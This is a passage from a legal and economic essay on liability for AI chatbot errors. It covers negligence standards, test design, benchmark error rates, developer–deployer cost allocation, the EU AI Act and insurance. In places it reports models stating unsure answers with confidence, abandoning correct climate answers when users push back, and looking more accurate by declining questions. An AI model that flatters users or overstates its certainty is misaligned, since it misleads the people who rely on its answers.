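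A hallucination is much harder to attribute to someone else. Neither a website nor the user provided the story about Mark Walters embezzling money. The closest precedent may be *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), in which a company collected criminal records and allegedly replaced the details of the charges with its own misleading summaries. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company from a suit under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because on those facts it had helped make the information inaccurate. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI would fall outside the immunity. His remark is not binding, and the Court has not ruled on the question.

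Section 230 immunity will most likely depend on how the AI system produced the falsehood. A company has a fair claim to immunity if its system's summary quotes a defamatory web page word for word, a weaker claim if the summary faithfully paraphrases the page, and almost none if the system fabricated the accusation. If courts granted broader immunity, Section 230 could bar defamation and negligent misstatement claims over answers, some product liability claims, and any state law requiring accurate answers. It would not affect advertising, securities or warranty claims over what a company says about its own system, because the company provided that information itself.

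Developers that defend a chatbot's answers as their own protected speech also risk undermining the defence that the information came from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of a ten-year-old girl sued over a video of a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her daughter, who died attempting it. A federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information provided by someone else, and it denied TikTok immunity for them. Other courts may not follow that reasoning, but it would apply more strongly to a developer that claimed a chatbot's answers as its own speech.

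## How to show that a system is too inaccurate

The evidence that a claimant or regulator needs depends on the fault standard. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two drugs are safe to combine. If the chain had guaranteed that every answer was true, its liability would be strict. The customer would have to prove that the answer was false and caused harm, and the chatbot's record with other customers would be irrelevant. Under strict product liability, the customer must also prove a defect.

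To prove negligence, the customer needs to compare the system with what careful companies achieve. One wrong answer is weak evidence, since even the best systems make mistakes. The customer would have a stronger case by showing that competing chatbots answer the same question correctly, or that a simple check against a published list of drug interactions would have caught the error. Mark Walters lost his lawsuit against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of this kind.

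If the chain advertised its chatbot as 98 percent accurate, a regulator would ask for a test on the kind of question customers ask it. Workado had no comparable test for its AI detector.

### The negligent falsehood standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed a standard that applies to individual answers. The paper defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. The standard ignores what the system "believed", partly because a developer could otherwise escape it by training a system to believe convenient falsehoods. It also does not require harm, which takes a lot of work to trace and is easy to miss.

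Evaluators would first decide whether the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known by the time of the evaluation. The acceptable risk depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounded. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail if the system presented it as certain. On questions that experts dispute, evaluators could penalise only overconfident statements.

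Evaluators would then decide whether an AI system of the time could have recognised the problem. If researchers discovered the drug interaction a week after the chatbot answered, the answer was not negligent. If the interaction was in a list that the chain should have given the chatbot, the chain may be responsible. Evaluators would ignore the particular model's weaknesses, because otherwise a company could excuse its mistakes by choosing a bad model.

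A negligence claim depends on the company's conduct, whereas this standard applies to the chatbot's answer. A careful company's chatbot could still generate a negligent falsehood, so a legislature that made companies liable for every such falsehood would impose a stricter duty than ordinary negligence.

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways of judging whether a falsehood was negligent. The simpler is to compare it with what similar systems would say in the same situation. In their example, an AI system selling hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would have said something much more accurate or said they did not know. This method works poorly for a new kind of product or in a market where one system dominates.

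The alternative is to score the statement for accuracy from 0 to 1. Human evaluators give one score, and a separate group of AI systems, trained to predict such scores, gives another. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, an answer that scores 0.05 from the evaluators and 0.1 from the AI systems would be negligent. If the AI systems had given it 0.8, the technology of the time probably could not have caught the mistake. This method does not need a rival product for comparison, and regulators could raise the threshold as systems improve. But evaluators may struggle to score statements consistently, and somebody has to pay for the benchmark systems.

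### When every system makes the same mistake

Either method can excuse an avoidable error if all the systems used for comparison share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since two models that agree on the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

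*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 prompts about computer code. Eleven prompts made every model hallucinate, and another 22 made all but one hallucinate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is weaker evidence of a shared defect, because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

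A claimant should therefore not rely only on comparisons with rival products. If every chatbot on the market misses a drug interaction that appears in a standard reference work, the customer can still argue that the pharmacy chain should have connected its chatbot to that work, or that a competent pharmacist would have caught the mistake. However, if the mistake was hard to detect by any affordable means, it helps the chain that other chatbots made it too.

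### Why models guess

Developers often reply that hallucinations are unavoidable. The proof by Kalai and colleagues that learning from text leads to errors supports this only for a base model, meaning one that has had no further training. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Leaving aside some usually small corrections, they show that:

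error rate of generated statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting statements

A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also generate false ones.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing instead. One study of ten popular tests found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

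The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and penalising errors accordingly. A right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. If *t* is 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is exactly 75 percent sure would then expect to gain 0.75 points from being right and lose 0.75 from being wrong, so it should answer only if it is more confident than that.

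*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that LLMs will always hallucinate at some minimum rate. Kalai and colleagues disagree, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Few people would pay for such a program, though. In a general chatbot, declining to answer prevents only the errors that the model can identify as doubtful, and a model can be wrong with high confidence.

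A developer can therefore say that it could not have prevented every error, but not that its error rate was beyond its control, because it decides how readily the model answers when unsure. Internal records can show what the developer knew about that choice. Anthropic, for example, reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A claimant could use such a finding to argue that the developer should have made the model express its uncertainty. The developer could reply that more caution would have deprived users of many correct answers, and a court would need figures for both the errors avoided and the correct answers lost.

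### Designing the test

A fair test of the pharmacy chatbot would have six steps:

1. Define the task and the users. Here, customers without medical training ask about combining medicines.
2. Draw a random sample of real questions from the chatbot's records, with customers' consent, and keep the original wording and any follow-up questions.
3. Have pharmacists grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and have a second pharmacist regrade some of them.
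4. Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.
5. Weight the errors by severity, but publish the unweighted counts too.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its sources change.

The original wording of a customer's question matters because a tidied version may be easier or harder to answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, hallucination rates differed by 21 percentage points depending on how the researchers framed the request.

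Companies often use another AI model to grade a system's answers because experts are expensive. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if the grader would have made the same mistake. A company that uses an AI grader should have experts check a sample of its marks and adjust the results accordingly.

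The test must also define what it counts, such as individual claims or whole answers. When OpenAI checked its o3 model on real ChatGPT conversations in 2025, 12.7 percent of the model's individual claims were wrong, but 22 percent of its answers contained at least one major error. The second figure is more useful to a customer who acts on a whole answer.

Evans and colleagues suggest accounting for severity by raising each statement's inaccuracy (1 minus its accuracy score) to a chosen power. With a power of 3, a half-truth that scores 0.5 counts as 0.125, so eight half-truths weigh as much as one complete falsehood. A pharmacy should also consider the consequences of each error, because a slightly wrong dose matters far more than a completely wrong opening time.

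An update can make a model worse in one respect while improving it in another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A test of Mythos 5 would therefore have understated how often Mythos 5.1 answers incorrectly.

### How many answers to check

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

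(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 answers without an error, the company can claim an error rate below about 1 percent. By the same formula, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 error-free summaries to support its claim. A pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need 5,000 hours to check that many, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the pharmacist found a single error, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 answers.

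The answers must be independent and come from a random sample. Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each produces 300,000 answers but mostly tests the same 3,000 pieces of knowledge.

Refuting an accuracy claim takes much less testing than supporting one. If a system is 98 percent accurate, a random sample of 100 answers will contain six or more errors only about 1.5 percent of the time, so a challenger who finds six has good evidence against the claim. If the claimed error rate is 1 in 100,000, one error in a random sample of 1,000 answers is enough, because that would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the claim were true. These figures hold only if the challenger doesn't choose the questions after seeing which ones the system gets wrong.

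### Looking accurate by declining to answer

A company can lower its system's error rate by having the system answer fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |

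By the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, o4-mini is slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. In the last row of the table, gpt-5-thinking-mini looks about twice as accurate.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected about 40,000 answers to coding requests from each of five models and checked the answers for software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of nonexistent packages per package named, 5.02 percent, but the lowest rate per request, 2.15 percent, mainly because it refused 31.5 percent of the requests. Leaving out the refusals raises its rate per request to about 3.1 percent.

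Refusals also make it harder to tell which system a test has measured. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused a request, it sometimes passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set better describes what a user receives, if the product being sold uses the same fallback.

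A pharmacy chatbot is often right to decline a question, especially if it refers the customer to a pharmacist. But a system that answers only ten easy questions in 1,000 can be 100 percent accurate, so an advertised accuracy rate should always come with the share of questions declined.

### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests models on difficult factual questions in business, the humanities and social sciences, science, health, law and software. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so declining to answer carries no penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it answered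 about 59 percent correctly and just under 5 percent incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69 percent for Fable 5.1. A lawyer who told a court that Fable 5.1 "hallucinates 69 percent of the time" would be seriously misleading the court, because the rate excludes the questions that the model answered correctly.

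These figures also overstate the errors that users see in ordinary conversation, because the company chose hard questions and removed those that most models could answer. They do show considerable progress, since leading models scored only slightly above zero on an easier version of the test in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

OpenAI reported a much lower rate for GPT-6 Astra on its own test. Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the September 3 announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. OpenAI changed it to 2 percent within hours and had restored 4.2 percent by the next evening. The company said that it had made fixes to give its best estimate and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, which is as much as the hallucination rate itself.

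Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not even published the number of test items. If there were 500, a measured error rate of 4.2 percent would mean 21 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 6 percent. With 50,000 items, the range would be only about 4.0 to 4.4 percent.

Recent results for law and medicine are harder to convert into error rates. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, tests models on 120 unpublished tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work, and one material hallucination reduces its score to zero, so a failed task may contain a hallucination or simply be incomplete. Das and colleagues did measure error rates on European legal questions, of 8 and 20 percent, but for a system built on the older GPT-5.

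In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench grades 5,000 conversations against criteria written by doctors. On a related test, HealthBench Professional, Forlini gives updated scores of 58.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 56.4 percent for Claude Opus 5. Answers can lose marks for omissions as well as errors, so these scores do not mean that more than 40 percent of the answers were false.

OpenAI has claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. This doesn't give the actual rate of hallucinated claims, which could have fallen from 20 percent to 9.5 percent or from 2 percent to 0.95 percent. In one of the worst recent results, major models failed 57 percent of financial questions, as Randall reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time,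 study finds* (2026). Without the questions and marking rules, a court cannot tell whether that figure reflects bad models or a hard test.

### When a good score misleads

A model may score well because the test questions, or discussions of them, were in its training text. A tester can check for this by keeping some questions secret. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so having seen the public questions probably had little effect on its results. A court should give less weight to a test whose questions have all been public for years.

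A low overall error rate can also hide a dangerously high error rate on some kinds of question. Suppose 95 percent of the pharmacy's questions concern common medicines, on which the chatbot errs 1 percent of the time, and 5 percent concern rare ones, on which it errs 30 percent of the time. Its overall error rate is 2.45 percent, but that figure is almost useless to a patient taking a rare medicine. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models hallucinate most about rare concepts, and notes that specialised terms are common in medicine and law. The pharmacy should report a separate error rate for each group of medicines and test enough questions in each group to make the rate meaningful.

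Test questions are often clearer than the ones real users ask. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday language and often start from a mistaken idea of the law, which a model may accept and build on. *HalluScore* (2026), which tested models in Arabic, supports the concern about mistaken premises. Questions with false premises misled every model tested, while plain knowledge questions caused the fewest hallucinations. Claude Sonnet gave factually wrong answers to 35.8 percent of *HalluScore*'s questions, but the researchers chose questions likely to cause errors, so that rate would overstate how often it errs in ordinary use.

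Real users also argue with a system's answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models tested eventually abandoned correct answers about climate change when users challenged them. A test that stopped after the first answer would have missed those errors, so the pharmacy's test should include conversations in which a customer insists that a dangerous combination is safe.

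Finally, the tested system may differ from the one that customers use. OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the reported scores were the model's highest at any level of effort, and Forlini reports that performance in ChatGPT may differ slightly. If the pharmacy pays for a cheaper setting that gives the model less time to reason, it needs a test at that setting before it can repeat the developer's figure.

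## Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

A test can show that a chatbot makes too many mistakes, but not which company should pay for them. The developer and the deployer could usually each have prevented some of the mistakes. Their contract may determine which of them pays, normally to the developer's advantage, but it does not bind a user who is not a party to it. A court or legislature must therefore decide whether the developer, the deployer, or both owe the user a duty.

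### Reasons for choosing one party

Suppose a tax company's chatbot tells a self-employed designer that she can deduct the cost of commuting to her studio, and she has to pay a penalty for claiming it. The most obvious reason to hold a company responsible is that it controlled the source of the error. If the model confuses commuting with business travel no matter what the tax company does, only the developer can retrain it. If the tax company connected the model to a faulty guide, the developer could have done little to prevent the error. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers and argues that liability for a failure can fall on whoever controls the layer that failed. This is hard to apply when a weak model, a vague instruction and a missing source may all have contributed to the same answer.

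Control has to include any control that a company could have exercised but did not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators could otherwise avoid liability by failing to control their systems.

The deployer usually knows more than the developer about how the model will be used, which is a reason to hold the deployer responsible. The tax company knows that people will file returns based on the answers, while the developer may supply the same model to florists and law firms.

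The developer can often spread the cost more widely by adding a fraction of a cent to the price of every answer, but a uniform surcharge makes careful deployers pay for careless ones.

Ability to pay matters because liability cannot deter a company beyond the value of its assets. A start-up with $100,000 in assets loses no more from $400,000 in claims than from $100,000. *Governing AI Agents* would therefore consider each party's resources to remedy harm as well as its ability to prevent it. But wealth alone is a poor reason to impose liability, since a rich developer may have been unable to prevent a particular mistake.

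A company that invites people to rely on its answers has a weak case for making them bear the loss when those answers are wrong. That company is usually the deployer, as in *Moffatt*, where the passenger trusted Air Canada's own website.

### Three economic tests

These reasons often conflict. Economists and judges have tried to make the choice more systematic by comparing the cost of preventing an accident with the cost of the accident.

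The best-known version comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

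*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Since most precautions only reduce a risk, a court should compare the burden of a precaution with the reduction in expected loss. Hand held that the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but none of the damage from the collision, which an attendant would not have prevented.

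Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) developed this idea into an alternative to the Hand formula. Under the Hand formula, the court decides whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under the alternative, the court decides which party was better placed to make that judgment and act on it, and holds that party strictly liable. If the developer is better placed than the deployer to weigh the cost of better training against the losses from a common tax error and act on the result, it pays for the losses and decides whether to improve the training.

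*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) added a distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Careful taxi drivers still injure some pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, the drivers do not pay for those injuries, so fares are too low and people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares cover the injuries and people take fewer rides.

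When the victims are the seller's own customers, whether negligence works as well as strict liability depends on whether they know the risk. In Shavell's example of food poisoning in restaurants, diners who know the risk that remains after the restaurant takes proper care allow for it in deciding how often to eat out, so the two rules work equally well. If diners underestimate the risk, they eat out too often under negligence. Under strict liability their mistake does not matter, provided that money can compensate them, because the price of the meal includes the expected harm. Chatbot users are probably more like the diners who underestimate the risk, since few of them know a system's error rate on their kind of question.

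Shavell's model leaves out the cost of lawsuits and assumes that courts judge care accurately. It also considers only injurers and victims, and reasonable care is harder to define when two companies jointly supply a product.

### Two hundred tax chatbots

In a hypothetical case, 200 deployers run tax-help chatbots on the same developer's model. Each chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a year, of which 2 percent, or 20,000, are wrong. Five percent of the wrong answers, or 1,000, cause a loss, and the average loss is $400. Each deployer's users therefore lose $400,000 a year, and all the users together lose $80 million.

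A deployer can check answers against official sources for $150,000 a year. This halves its errors and saves its users $200,000, so the checking passes the Hand test. The developer can improve the model for $5 million a year and cut errors everywhere by 10 percent. This would save users $8 million, so the improvement passes too.

The table adds the cost of these precautions to the remaining losses. It also gives the totals if the developer's improvement cuts errors by 20 percent for the same $5 million.

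| Precautions taken | Total cost with a 10 percent cut | Total cost with a 20 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $80 million |
| Developer's improvement only | $77 million | $69 million |
| Deployers' checks only | $70 million | $70 million |
| Both | $71 million | $67 million |

If the developer's improvement cuts losses by 10 percent, the cheapest arrangement is for the deployers to check and the developer to do nothing. The checks halve the losses to $40 million, so the improvement would then save only $4 million and cost $5 million. If the improvement cuts losses by 20 percent, it saves $8 million even after the checks, so both precautions are worthwhile.

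The reasonable care each company owes therefore depends on what the other does and on how many deployers are careful. The 10 percent improvement prevents $40,000 of losses at a deployer that does not check its answers and $20,000 at one that does, so it is worth $5 million only if fewer than 150 of the 200 deployers check. A developer that cannot see which of its customers run checks does not know whether the improvement is worth the money.

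When a court applies the Hand formula to one company, it also has to decide what to assume about the other. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) describes three approaches. Suppose that in the 10 percent case neither the developer nor any deployer took precautions.

- If the court considers each company separately, both are negligent, since each precaution was worthwhile on its own. Companies that want to avoid liability will then take both, and the total will be $71 million instead of $70 million.
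- If the court considers what the other company actually did, both are again negligent. But the developer would not have been if the deployers had checked.
- If the court assumes that the other company took the care it should have taken, only the deployers are negligent.

The last approach is the usual one in economic theory, and it gives the developer no reason to pay for an improvement that adds too little to justify its cost. It also requires the most information, because the court must work out the cheapest combination of precautions before it can judge either company. Feldman and Kim show that Hand's own ruling could encourage waste, because paying an attendant would have added little protection if the tug's crew had secured the barge properly.

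### Who pays for the errors that remain

In the 10 percent case, users still lose $40 million a year even when every deployer checks its answers. Under a negligence rule, users bear that loss because the deployers took reasonable care and the developer had no worthwhile precaution left to take. Under strict liability, the liable company pays for it.

For each answer, the check costs 15 cents and the remaining expected loss is 20 cents. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that passes on its costs includes only the 15 cents in the price of an answer. A user who believes the chatbot never makes mistakes will think that 15 cents is the full cost of its precautions and errors. If the deployer is strictly liable, the price includes all 35 cents and the deployer compensates users who lose money. Some people would then stop asking questions that are worth less to them than the true cost of answering.

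Strict liability on the developer alone would give a worse result unless the companies could bargain at little expense. The deployers would have no reason to check, so only the developer would take its step, and the total cost would be $77 million. The developer would do better to pay each of the 200 deployers $150,000 for checks that save $200,000, but it would then have to make sure they did the checks.

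If only the deployers were strictly liable, each would check, but no single deployer would buy the 20 percent improvement, because it would cost $5 million and save that deployer $40,000. The developer could solve this by making the improvement and charging each deployer $25,000 more for the model. Deployers would agree to that price only if they could verify the gain in accuracy, which is another reason to require developers to publish verifiable error rates.

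Splitting every loss equally could be the worst rule. In the 10 percent case, a deployer's check would save the deployer only $100,000, half of what it saves users, so the deployer would not spend $150,000 on it. The developer would not make its improvement either, because that would cost $5 million and save the developer only $4 million. The total would return to $80 million.

The law can avoid this by dividing the loss only when everyone has been careful. A deployer that skipped the check would pay the full $400,000. One that checked would spend $150,000 on the check and pay half of the remaining $200,000 loss, for a total of $250,000. It would therefore choose to check. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) analyses a similar rule for injurers and victims. It traces the idea to the seventeenth-century jurists Grotius and Pufendorf, and argues that sharing can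 work better than placing the whole loss on one party, especially when both contribute similar risks or when neither can easily bear a large loss. By that reasoning, a small tax company and its users might sensibly share a loss that could ruin either.

### Fine-tuning, and developers that run their own chatbots

Suppose one of the 200 tax companies fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its advisers' past emails, and the chatbot starts quoting deduction limits from ten years ago. The company chose the emails and could have removed the outdated ones. It would be hard to blame the developer, who never saw them.

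The cause is often less clear, but a court can order a comparison. An expert would ask the original model and the fine-tuned one the same question many times, with the same instructions and sources. If the original nearly always answers correctly and the fine-tuned model does not, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If both make the mistake equally often, the deployer has not made the model worse and the developer remains a proper defendant. The expert should also count how often each model's answers express uncertainty, because fine-tuning can remove the caution the developer built in. Henderson and colleagues favour this kind of attention to technical design over either blanket immunity or broad liability for AI companies.

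A developer may still share responsibility for a fine-tuned model. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service and knows that the process tends to make the model overconfident, it should warn its customers.

A developer that runs its own chatbot bears any duty of accuracy alone. If it must pay for its users' losses, it has an incentive to find the cheapest combination of better training and source checks. Holding both roles does not determine the fault standard, however. The company in the Hangzhou case controlled both the model and the chatbot, but it won because it had been careful.

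The developer's own chatbot can also be used as evidence against the developer. If the developer checks tax answers against official sources in its own product but does not offer deployers the same safeguard, it can hardly argue that the safeguard was impossible. It may still be able to show that the deployer could have added the check more cheaply.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Often the developer receives no payment, has no contract with the deployer and does not know who is using the model. The developer cannot withdraw or remotely repair downloaded copies.

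Most of the reasons for choosing one party then favour putting the duty on the deployer. The deployer can test the model as long as it likes, retrain it and decide what to use it for. Only the deployer can change its copy, so earlier test results remain valid until it does. The developer charges no price through which it could spread the cost of users' losses, so strict liability would mostly give it a reason to stop publishing models.

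The developer still controlled the training and knew what its own tests had found. If it published a false accuracy figure or hid a serious weakness found in testing, a deployer that relied on the publication should be able to recover its losses from the developer. The developer's duty would cover what it knew and said at release, because extending the duty to every later use would require the developer to supervise people it doesn't know.

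Many deployers rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it on its own computers. That company has a contract, receives a fee and can replace a faulty version, so it can take on some of a continuing supplier's duties, such as giving notice of changes. But it did not train the model, so it should not be responsible for the training unless it has promised to be.

The gap is most serious when the deployer is small. If a two-person firm downloads a free model, uses it to give tax advice and causes $400,000 of losses, there may be nobody who can compensate the users. A legislature could require companies that give advice in risky fields to carry insurance, whichever model they use. This would protect users without making the developer liable for losses caused by everyone who downloads its model.

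### A deployer that cannot test properly

Many deployers use a closed model through the developer's servers and know little about how the developer trained or tested it. They can still test it with their own questions, so a company that tests nothing has no excuse. But a small company can easily miss a rare error and may not know which subjects need extra testing.

The developer should bear the loss when it withheld information about a known weakness that the deployer could not reasonably have found. It should also bear losses from an unannounced change. Suppose a tax company tests its chatbot in January and finds an error rate of 2 percent. The developer then replaces the model without notice, and the rate rises to 3 percent. Over a year, the change would cause 10,000 more wrong answers and $200,000 more in losses. The tax company's tests were sound when it ran them, and only the developer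 knew that they were out of date.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the deployer knew how little it had been told. A company that receives no information about a model's performance on medical questions can decline to use it for them. If it uses the model anyway, it has chosen to risk its patients' health, and it should be liable to them even if it can recover some of the damages from the developer.

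Colorado has written part of this division into law. SB 26-189, the May 2026 replacement for the state's AI Act, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data and proper operation, according to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Deployers must keep records, explain unfavourable decisions and let people correct inaccurate personal data. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

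In discrimination cases over these decisions, Colorado will divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the system for something other than its intended purpose. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says that the developer's liability extends to uses it marketed or agreed to by contract. A developer that advertised a tool for screening tenants therefore could not easily avoid liability by defining the intended purpose more narrowly in the manual.

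The rule covers discrimination, not false answers in general. A legislature could adapt it to false answers by making developers responsible for errors in the uses they promote, and deployers responsible for errors in the uses the developer warned against.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, terms that do not exactly match the American ones. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a tax chatbot on another firm's model and offers it under its own brand would usually be the chatbot's provider, while the other firm would be the model's provider.

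The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems.

| Role | Example | Main duties that bear on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer of a large language model | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A software firm that sells a credit-scoring system | Manage risks, test the system, state its accuracy, make human oversight possible and correct faults |
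| Deployer of a high-risk system | A bank that uses the system to assess borrowers | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, use suitable input data and report serious problems |

This arrangement largely assigns each duty to the party that can carry it out. The bank cannot redesign the scoring system, but it can make sure that its income data for applicants is up to date and that a trained employee reviews doubtful results.

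A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that turns a general chatbot into a tool for approving loans takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally still give the deployer the information and technical help it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a change.

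Fine-tuning a general-purpose model rarely makes a company the provider of that model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, this generally happens only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write the technical documentation, but it would be a poor test of liability for a wrong answer, because a tax company could ruin a model's accuracy on one subject with a tiny amount of bad training data.

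Model providers' duties do not depend on who builds the final product. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies whether a developer uses its model in its own system or supplies it to another company. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act.

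European governments agreed with EU lawmakers in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions this agreement among the pressures that led Colorado to retreat. Even when its duties apply, the EU Act is enforced mainly through fines and orders and does not set compensation for an injured person. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. An injured user must therefore rely on national law or on the new product liability directive, which allows claims against a component maker as well as the manufacturer.

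### Indemnities and insurance

The company that owes the user a duty may not be the one that ends up paying. If a court orders a developer to pay $200,000 to a tax company's users, but the tax company had agreed to indemnify the developer against such claims, the tax company bears the cost. The users still receive their money, but the developer has less reason to improve its model.

An indemnity makes sense if the company giving it controls the risk. A tax company, for example, can reasonably promise to cover claims that arise from its own outdated sources. An indemnity is a bad arrangement if the developer uses standard terms to make deployers pay for the developer's own carelessness. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, Colorado's new law makes an indemnity unenforceable if it would cover a developer's or deployer's own violations of the state's discrimination law.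 An indemnity also depends on the company's ability to pay, so a developer cannot count on one from a bankrupt start-up.

Insurance spreads the cost across many companies and makes it more likely that users will receive compensation. Its effect on errors depends on how the insurer sets premiums. In the example, a strictly liable deployer has expected losses of $400,000 without the check and $200,000 with it. If the insurer charges deployers $200,000 less for checking, they will spend the $150,000 it costs. If everyone pays the same premium, an insured deployer saves nothing by checking, unless it must pay part of each claim itself.

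Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI because many losses can occur at once. An insurer can predict roughly how many of 200 restaurants will have a kitchen fire, but one faulty update could make 200 tax chatbots give the same wrong deadline, and every deployer may make a claim in the same month. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A deployer should therefore check whether its policy covers a chatbot's mistakes.

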